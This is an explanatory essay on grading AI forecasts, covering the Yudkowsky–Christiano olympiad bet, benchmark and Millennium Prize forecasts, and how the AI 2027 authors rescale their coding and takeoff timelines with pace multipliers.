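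If an AI wins gold, the multiplier is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should then trust him twice as much. Yudkowsky gave an 84% chance that no AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 92%. If none does, the multiplier is 0.92/0.84, or about 1.095, in Christiano's favour. The base-2 logarithm of a multiplier gives its value in bits, and log₂ 1.095 is about 0.13, which Christiano rounded to an eighth of a bit.

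This is the same calculation as the log score. On a gold medal, Yudkowsky's log score is ln 0.16, or −1.83, and Christiano's is ln 0.08, or −2.53. The difference is 0.69, which is ln 2, or one bit.

The stakes are unequal because both men expected no gold, and an observer learns little about which of them to trust when something happens that both thought likely. If each man starts with 1,000 units of credit and they bet at odds based on the average of their forecasts, 12%, Christiano puts up 333 units and Yudkowsky puts up 45. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano 667, a ratio of two to one. If not, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955, a ratio of about 1.095.

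Both men should be happy with these terms, since Yudkowsky gains 0.05 bits on average if the true chance is 16%, and Christiano gains 0.04 if it is 8%. Those averages are tiny compared with the full bit Yudkowsky gained, so the result of a single bet depends heavily on luck. If they had made eight independent bets at the same probabilities, Christiano would have ended with twice Yudkowsky's weight if none of the events happened, and the two would have finished almost level if exactly one did. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred "a bigger portfolio of bets", but they hadn't found more.

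The phrase "at least 16%" was also a problem, because only an exact probability can be scored. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would have let him win more if there was a gold medal but made him lose more if there wasn't. At 30%, for example, he would have stood to win 1.9 bits and lose 0.4. He didn't name one, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. Christiano's forecast for the version with the looser deadline was 10%, so Yudkowsky would have won only two-thirds of a bit on that version with his 16%.

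Even so, Yudkowsky thought there was an 84% chance that this wouldn't happen. One commenter on the post put the chance that it would at 30%, and by the same rule is now nearly one bit ahead of Yudkowsky. Credit of this kind only compares forecasters with each other, so a forecaster's weight can double just because their forecast was less wrong than another's.

### What Christiano said he would change his mind about

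Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his view of AI. He gave a 25% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, would arrive by 2040, and he thought gold might raise this to 40% "or something like that". He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes enormously powerful suddenly instead of over years of visible progress, from 30% to perhaps 50%. And he would accept that his forecasts had been too confident in general.

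These are updates about the world, separate from the credit to Yudkowsky. The two are easy to confuse because the multiplier for transformative AI is also two. Going from 25% to 40% takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so Christiano must have thought gold by 2025 was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Given his overall 8%, the two probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%, respectively.

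Christiano also said the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested so little in theorem proving that there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, so he thought the result would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete. He thought other questions would test his beliefs about smooth progress better, but he and Yudkowsky had not found any on which they disagreed. He added that his updates would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems. That happened, so by his own reasoning he should have ended up a little below 40% and 50%.

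### From credit to an AGI date

An invented example shows how much a bit of credit can change an AGI forecast. Ines gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2040, and Tom gives 60%. They also forecast olympiad gold, Ines at 8% and Tom at 16%. An observer who trusts them equally takes the average of their AGI forecasts, 42.5%. After the gold medal Tom has twice Ines's weight, and the weighted average is

(25 + 2 × 60) / 3 = 48.3%

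With no gold medal, it would have fallen to 41.7%. Before the result, the observer gives gold a 12% chance, and the average of 48.3% and 41.7%, weighted by the chances of gold and no gold, is again 42.5%. The two figures should match because nobody should be able to predict which way new evidence will move them on average.

A full bit of credit, earned on an unlikely outcome, therefore moves the observer's forecast by about six percentage points. More credit would move it further, but never past Tom's own 60%. For the forecast to reach 55%, Tom would need six times Ines's weight, which takes about 2.6 bits.

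The example so far assumes that neither forecaster learned anything from the medal. Suppose instead that Ines reacts as Christiano planned to and raises her forecast from 25% to 40%, while Tom stays at 60%. The average is then 50% with equal weights and 53.3% with double weight for Tom. Most of the increase comes from Ines changing her mind, and Tom's extra weight adds about three points. Both changes are legitimate as long as Ines moved because of what she learned about AI and not because she now trusts Tom more, which would count his success twice.

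### Is a full bit too much?

Christiano's post originally said that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter objected that this was "far too strong", particularly as neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano's by 1.005 if Christiano won. The commenter also wanted to account for more details, such as the year of a gold medal, since one in 2022 should have raised Yudkowsky's weight more than one in 2025.

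Christiano largely conceded, though he still thought the doubling was right if the two men were the only experts an observer could choose between. He accepted that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Other evidence about the two men might also overlap with the bet. He moved the claim to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

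The disagreement is about how closely the olympiad guesses were connected to each man's wider view of AI, and we can put a number on that. Let h be the chance that the guesses really did follow from those views. If they did, the two views gave gold 16% and 8%. If they didn't, we can suppose that both views gave it the average, 12%. The weight ratio after a gold medal is then

(0.12 + 0.04h) / (0.12 − 0.04h)

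When h is 1, the ratio is 2, the full bit. When h is one half, it is 1.4. The commenter's 1.05 corresponds to an h of only about 7%. For Ines and Tom, these ratios give the following chances of AGI by 2040:

| Tom's weight relative to Ines's | Ines stays at 25% | Ines moves to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| 1.05 | 42.9% | 50.2% |
| 1.4 | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 53.3% |

There are good reasons to think h was well below 1. Yudkowsky reached his figure by doubling someone else's, and Christiano's own forecast doubled within days because he had read some old exam papers. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, the same medal would have earned Yudkowsky two bits, even though both men's beliefs about AI would have been the same. Christiano wrote on Manifold in 2025 that he thought he had at first overestimated the olympiad's difficulty because people tend to do this with their own subjects,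 and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they disagreed most. The choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

But Christiano attributed his error only partly to haste. In the same comment he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that this was the main reason his forecast was in trouble. His doubts about gold partly reflected how fast he expected AI to improve, and in this case it improved faster. A multiplier of 1.05 therefore seems too small, though a full bit is still hard to justify.

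Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold before the contest that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had been settled, and he hoped they would write it up. Neither appears to have published an account. Christiano confirmed the result, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he made the updates he had planned. Mowshowitz noted in July 2025 that many people by then gave a 40% chance to transformative AI by dates like 2029 rather than 2040. Yudkowsky has not published a probability distribution, so an observer who wants to give him extra credit has no AGI date to apply it to.

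## Mathematics forecasts from school competitions to the Millennium Prize problems

The olympiad bet was between two people and covered one question. Larger groups have been forecasting AI's progress in mathematics since 2021, from school competition problems to the most famous open problems, and their biggest errors have been underestimates.

### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, the set of competition problems, which Steinhardt's group had created. The best score on it was then 6.9%. Another was MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. The other two tested whether AI could understand short videos and whether it could recognise images altered to fool it. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that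 pays people for accuracy, and each question had a prize fund of $5,000.

The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. They had not expected AI to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly optimistic. AI also improved somewhat faster than they expected on video, but somewhat more slowly on the altered images.

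The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google released on 30 June, the day the forecast resolved. If Google had released it a day later, the best score on record at resolution would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they would have been just as wrong about what AI could do, and their MMLU forecast would have missed either way.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which explains some, but not most, of the overconfidence. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 90% chance that a score of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong general record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

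Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Metaculus gave very similar forecasts and did about as well. Steinhardt ranked both ahead of the participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, though the participants' forecasts were for 2024, so he could judge them only provisionally. Hypermind came last because the MMLU result was again far outside its range. The wording mattered again, because the MATH question didn't allow calculators and an AI that could run its own code scored 84.3% that August.

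The 2023 round shows the risk of overcorrecting. Anyone who had concluded from 2022 that all forecasts of AI mathematics were far too slow, and had raised their own well above Steinhardt's, would have overshot on MATH. Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check them against what happened. He had named most of the actual sources of improvement but had forgotten that companies would also train larger models on more data. His mostly correct reasons are better evidence of skill than his two percentiles, which he acknowledged were a tiny sample.

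None of this points to a particular AGI date. Steinhardt didn't give one when he graded the forecasts, though one commenter remembered him arguing that AGI was 80 years away and asked whether he still thought so. Metaculus did well with its July 2022 forecasts. Its date for an early form of AGI was 2036 at the time, but had moved to 2043 by September. Different people answer each Metaculus question, so those who were right about MATH may have had little influence on either date. Lifland did badly in 2022 and moved his AGI median earlier, partly because of his error. Anyone who trusts his forecasts less because of that error should consider that he has already learned from it.

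### How much the olympiad gold revealed

The 2025 gold medal surprised most people who had made forecasts in 2022, but it should have surprised few who had followed AI mathematics in spring 2025. Epoch AI compared the six problems using ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that OpenAI's and Google's models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000. The 2025 olympiad had one hard problem instead of the usual two.

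AI had already solved harder problems than those five. A version of Google's Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 international contest. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when given four attempts. The new models' results therefore showed only that their ability was somewhere between 25 and 50, a very wide range.

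Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they produced five proofs without a logical gap, all of which they needed for gold. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of five problems will solve all five 33% of the time, and one with a 95% chance will do so 77% of the time. Better reliability can therefore make a model likely to win gold even if it can't solve harder problems than before.

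This makes a medal threshold a rough way to award credit. If the 2025 contest had included a second hard problem, the same models might have solved only four problems. The gold cutoff might also have been lower, so they could have either won gold or missed it. Yudkowsky would have gained a full bit if they won and lost an eighth of a bit if they missed, even though the models' abilities were the same.

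Yudkowsky still deserves credit despite Epoch AI's argument, which is about how much people learned from the contest beyond what they knew in early July 2025. He and Christiano had made their forecasts more than three years earlier, and most of the evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano expected appeared before the contest began. If they had forecast the difficulty rating of the hardest problem AI would solve each year, Yudkowsky would have earned the credit gradually, and it would have depended less on one set of problems.

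### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems

Unlike olympiad problems, the seven Millennium Prize problems had no known solutions when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. A few weeks after the 2025 olympiad, the LEAP survey asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

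The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might do so within 18 months. They also pointed to the olympiad medals and argued that mathematics suits AI because its results can be verified. The doubters replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Many thought a solution would require new concepts that current language models couldn't supply. One expert cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from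 making a serious contribution to the problems.

Other doubters relied on the prize's rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The survey counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

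A solution therefore had to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Mayland gave this a 2% chance, and was pleased to have found a rule that would help his Brier score. He gave 40% by 2030, twice the median, and 80% by 2040. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, and he spent much of his effort deciding whether to believe it. He also thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040, which might make the problems solvable. His mathematics forecast therefore depended partly on his view of AGI, so we can't treat the two as separate opinions.

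A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI to settle a Millennium problem without human help and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. When 14 people had answered, the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030. By the time 17 had answered, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance before 2030 had fallen to 26.5%. With so few forecasters, one or two new ones could explain the change.

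### Two solutions and no resolution

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down in this way for a fluid under a smooth outside force. The solution came about two months after the end of the period Hassabis had given, and from a different company.

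On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Even after the Navier–Stokes solution, superforecasters on the LEAP panel had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

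Neither result has resolved the 2025 LEAP question. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that computers had verified the Riemann proof but said reaching the necessary human understanding would be arduous. The institute also stood by the principles behind its rules, which it wrote when computer checking was much less advanced.

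Because of the two-year rule, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no. Mayland's Brier score on it will then be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. A forecaster who foresaw both proofs but overlooked the rule, and so said 90%, would get 0.81, the worst score of the three, despite having understood AI best. Even the 2030 question could resolve no. More than seven years passed between the publication of the Poincaré proof and the award of that prize, and a similar delay would push the Navier–Stokes decision well into the 2030s.

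The rules also make it hard to tell how wrong the experts were about AI. An expert who gave 20% for 2030 may have thought AI had little chance of solving a Millennium problem this decade, or may have thought a solution was likely but expected the institute to take years to accept it. The 2040 forecasts are easier to interpret, because a few years' delay matters less. If the 2040 question resolves yes, an expert who said 81% will score about 1.4 bits higher than one who said 30%.

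A strict judge could keep the Metaculus question open for a different reason, by deciding that neither OpenAI's agents nor Claude was "operating independently", even though both did things that most forecasters had not expected for years. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, moved more agents to it after an early success on a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

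### Were the forecasters wrong about AI or about mathematics?

The LEAP experts were also cautious about AI progress in general. Murphy and colleagues asked them which of three scenarios would best describe the world in 2030. On average they gave 23% to rapid progress, the scenario closest to what the heads of AI companies were predicting, and 28% to slow progress, in which AI improves little beyond its 2025 level. In spring 2026, before either proof, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. Whether they should now move that date much earlier depends on why AI progressed so fast in mathematics.

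One explanation is that the experts underestimate AI in general. Many of the doubters' reasons applied beyond mathematics. Some expected AI to need an entirely new design before it could produce deep ideas, a belief that would also support a late AGI date. If that belief was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, it may also be wrong about law or biology. Yudkowsky took the proof as a sign of danger, calling the hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

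The other explanation is that AI advanced faster in mathematics than in other fields because computers can check proofs. An AI company can have a model attempt a huge number of problems, use a program to mark the answers, and train the model on its successes. Thousands of agents can follow bad ideas for days, since a failed proof wastes only computing time. Few other jobs provide feedback that is so certain and so easy to get. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

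In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In mathematics, the easier task was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and the harder one was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. Cotra already had a good short-term record, having finished third of 421 people in a survey of predictions about AI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

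By August, she reported in *Hurtling Through 2026*, AI had done the first. It had also settled more than a dozen open research questions. She thought this met the second "in spirit", although AI might not yet be able to explain its results well enough to write the paper. AI was roughly as good at organising events and making videos as she had expected. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure it could manage a child's birthday party.

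Her results are useful because the same person made all the forecasts at the same time. If her only mistake had been to underestimate AI in general, AI should have beaten her forecasts by a similar amount in every field. It beat them by clearly more in mathematics, which supports the second explanation. But she also found that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had forecast overall, so the first explanation is probably partly right too. She decided against automatically raising her probabilities for much more extreme events, such as AI taking over AI research, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those.

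Automatic checking can't fully explain AI's progress in mathematics, though. The models that won olympiad gold wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no program could reliably check. Epoch AI found this the most interesting thing about the medal, because many other kinds of work are also hard to verify but easy for an expert to recognise as good. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before Lean had checked the whole of it, although Lean may have helped with parts of the search. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. If AI can learn to judge an argument without a mechanical checker, mathematics' lead over other fields may not last.

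We can quantify the two explanations using diagnostic value, which is how much two views of AGI's arrival differ in their predictions of a near-term result. We can treat the average LEAP expert as one person who gives rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, or odds of 23 to 77. As in the olympiad bet, after the two proofs that person should multiply the odds by how many times more likely the proofs were with rapid progress than without it.

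| How many times likelier the proofs were under rapid progress | New chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 64% |

Readers who think mathematics is a special case should choose a number near the top of the table, and those who think the proofs required general intelligence should choose one near the bottom. Cotra's results don't fit either extreme, so a number between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable, which would put the chance of rapid progress between 31% and 47%. The two proofs should count as little more than one piece of evidence, because they came within eleven weeks of each other and from the same generation of AI.

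For an individual expert, the reason behind a low forecast matters more than the number. An expert who said 10% by 2030 because of the prize rules made no mistake about AI and has no cause to change an AGI date, but one who said 10% because they believed language models can't produce new ideas should reconsider theirs. The reason also matters when a forecast succeeds. An expert who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem because computers can check proofs was right about mathematics, but that is no reason to trust their date for AI that can do every office job. LEAP asked its panel to explain their forecasts, so a grader could separate these cases.

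It isn't yet clear whether the doubters were wrong about new ideas. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either. If it turns out to combine known methods on an enormous scale, the doubters will have been right about how AI works even though they underestimated what it could prove, and the proof will weaken the case for their late AGI dates less than it now seems to.

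## Coding milestones and forecasters who revise their own dates

Forecasters can also use their own near-term records to correct their AGI dates. If AI is improving at two thirds of the predicted speed, they can extend the remaining timeline to match. The AI Futures Project has done this publicly since February 2026, using its scenario *AI 2027*. Coding matters most in these revisions because the group expects AI to automate programming first and AI research soon afterwards, which would make AI progress much faster.

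### Stretching a scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025 with many numerical predictions, including benchmark scores, company revenues and computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained how to use them. A forecaster writes a detailed path, waits, and checks that events are roughly following it. The forecaster then estimates how fast events are moving along the path and adjusts the rest of it accordingly. This estimate, called a pace multiplier, is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 0.75 means three quarters as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a multiplier for each prediction, averaged the multipliers within categories, and combined the categories.

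To find the new date of a later event, divide its distance from publication by the multiplier. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, between January and December 2027. This takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. With a multiplier of 0.65,

21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months

so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even this was too early, because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for that, their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

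### The February 2026 grading

The overall figure of about 65% combined very different results. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Computing power was mostly growing on schedule, as far as outsiders could tell, but AI was speeding up research less than the authors had expected.

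Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned. So the coding miss is not a sign that people with early AGI dates forecast worse than everyone else.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of their qualitative descriptions had held up, such as that of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. But they had imagined the leading AI company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now put the lead at two months or less. A pace multiplier can't capture this error, though a closer race might change how companies behave during a takeoff.

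### How the average changes the date

The takeoff dates depend heavily on how one combines the predictions. Simple division, with no allowance for slower growth later, gives these dates:

| Method of averaging | Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Categories, headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
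| Individual predictions, mean | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The individual averages are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven had a mean multiplier of 1, the other eight would have a mean of 0.53. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a good reason to prefer averaging by category, a method that made their own scenario look worse. They were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI.

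Lifland and Kokotajlo also published a graph of how they expected METR's task time horizon to grow, but they mistakenly drew a curve that didn't match the one their model produced. They reported that the real horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, was growing at 0.66 times the pace on the graph and 1.04 times the pace in the model. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging them as forecasters, because the graph is what they published, while 1.04 shows only whether AI is keeping up with their model.

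### Three grades for one benchmark prediction

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment from October 2025, graded the scenario more favorably than its own authors later did. It put progress behind schedule by "weeks, not months", mainly because it counted scores from models that made many attempts at each problem in parallel and submitted the best one. On that basis, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September, one month late and three points below the scenario's forecast. The grader estimated that AI had taken five months to make the progress the scenario expected in four, or 0.8 times the predicted pace.

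A commenter objected that parallel attempts should then count toward the starting score too. An earlier Claude model had scored 70.3% with parallel attempts before the scenario came out. From that starting score, the authors had predicted a gain of about three points a month and AI had gained two, for a multiplier of 0.67. Without parallel attempts, the multiplier is 2.5/13, or 0.19. The prediction's multiplier can therefore be 0.19, 0.67 or 0.8, depending on which scores the grader accepts.

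The scenario's other benchmark target for mid-2025 was a score of 65% on OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer. By the time anyone could check this prediction, OSWorld's makers had replaced the benchmark with a corrected version. One older model scored 8 points higher on the new version than on the old one, and another scored 7 points lower, so nobody can reliably convert new scores into old ones.

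In February 2026, the same month the authors did their grading, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it's hard to say whether the authors' real error about coding ability was larger or smaller than it looked.

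### The August grading

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put AI progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Progress may have sped up since February, but they also stopped counting the benchmark targets for mid-2025 and the computing targets for late 2025, so the miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer lowered the average.

It makes sense to drop a target from the previous summer and use newer measures when estimating how far along the path AI was in August 2026. But anyone judging the forecasters' skill should keep every prediction, because a forecaster who can drop old misses will appear to improve each year even if their skill stays the same.

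The largest error among the remaining numbers was about public interest in AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors used to measure it. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. They also admitted a miss that the numbers didn't include. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together under state direction in mid-2026, and as far as they could tell, this had not happened.

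### How the authors' dates moved

The Automated Coder, which would replace human software engineers, is the milestone the group has forecast most often. The three authors' medians were:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | no forecast |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | no forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

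The dates could move earlier even though the grading found progress slower than in the scenario, because the scenario had always been faster than its authors' median expectations. One of them had put it at about the 80th percentile for speed. In its April update, the AI Futures Project pointed out that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would still produce an Automated Coder in 2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that newspapers had made substantial errors about its changing dates. Several had compared the most likely year forecast in 2025 with a later median, which made the delay look longer than it was.

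Two other revisions contributed more than the multiplier to the changes in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the task time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. If the horizon starts at an hour and a half and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes just over 10 doublings, or about 42 months at the new rate. Together, the two changes bring the date forward by two years. His published dates were earlier still because his model assumes that progress speeds up. The new doubling time came from METR's data, but the lower requirement came from how impressed he was by Claude Opus 4.6, a judgement that nobody can score.

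In August the pace multiplier moved Kokotajlo's date by one month. He calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028. He based most of his forecast on three other methods, which used task time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The group's simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, with a doubling time of five months, and thought an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. This date is very sensitive to the starting point. If current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date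 would be April 2030. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in April 2026. With that starting point and the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from staff surveys, the date would be January 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident as a result. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the authors might have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence when the same person chooses the inputs to all of them.

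The medians also don't show how much the authors differ on the later possibilities. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, but Halstead's 90% date was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. A multiplier helps little here, because Lifland's late dates come from the possibility that something will block progress, and sixteen months at 80% of the expected pace can't rule that out.

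### Constant pace or constant delay?

Dividing every date by one multiplier assumes that AI will keep falling behind the scenario at the same rate. But in the scenario, AI progress speeds itself up, because better AI does more of the research on the next AI. A small delay at the start could stay small or grow.

These possibilities differ most for the speed-up of research. In February the multiplier for this measure was only 0.17, and dividing 21 months by 0.17 puts the start of the takeoff in 2035. Kokotajlo replied to a critic that this conclusion would be wrong. After publication, the authors had decided that AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had thought. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original figure for the scenario's start, even though growth since April had been about as fast as they expected. On this reading, AI is about nine months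 behind and will stay that far behind, so the takeoff begins in October 2027.

Kokotajlo's explanation is reasonable, but it depends on a baseline that the authors themselves revised and that nobody can observe directly. It also shows that a multiplier can be badly misleading when the starting point is wrong.

The choice matters less for the overall figure, but it still matters. After nine months at 65% of the expected pace, AI was about three months behind:

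| Assumption | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays three months behind | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| AI continues at 65% of the pace | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| The same, but computing power and staff grow more slowly | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Stretching also lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to 18, and there is no strong reason why it should. Once AI is doing most of the research, the speed of progress depends on how good AI is at it, which may have little to do with how quickly benchmark scores rose in 2025. The authors estimated this interval without the multiplier. In February, Kokotajlo's median was about one year and Lifland's was about two.

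### METR's estimate of research speed

The measure that was furthest behind in the August grading was ahead of the scenario three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took 11 weeks, estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up of 1.7 from these estimates, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later.

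November 2026 was 19 months after publication, and by this measure AI had covered 24 months of the scenario, a multiplier of about 1.26. Dividing 21 months by 1.26 puts the start of takeoff in August 2026. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and helps cause the later acceleration. By November 2026, AI had apparently produced the acceleration that the scenario places after March 2027, but no company had announced a superhuman coder. Events were happening in a different order than in the scenario, which no single multiplier can correct for.

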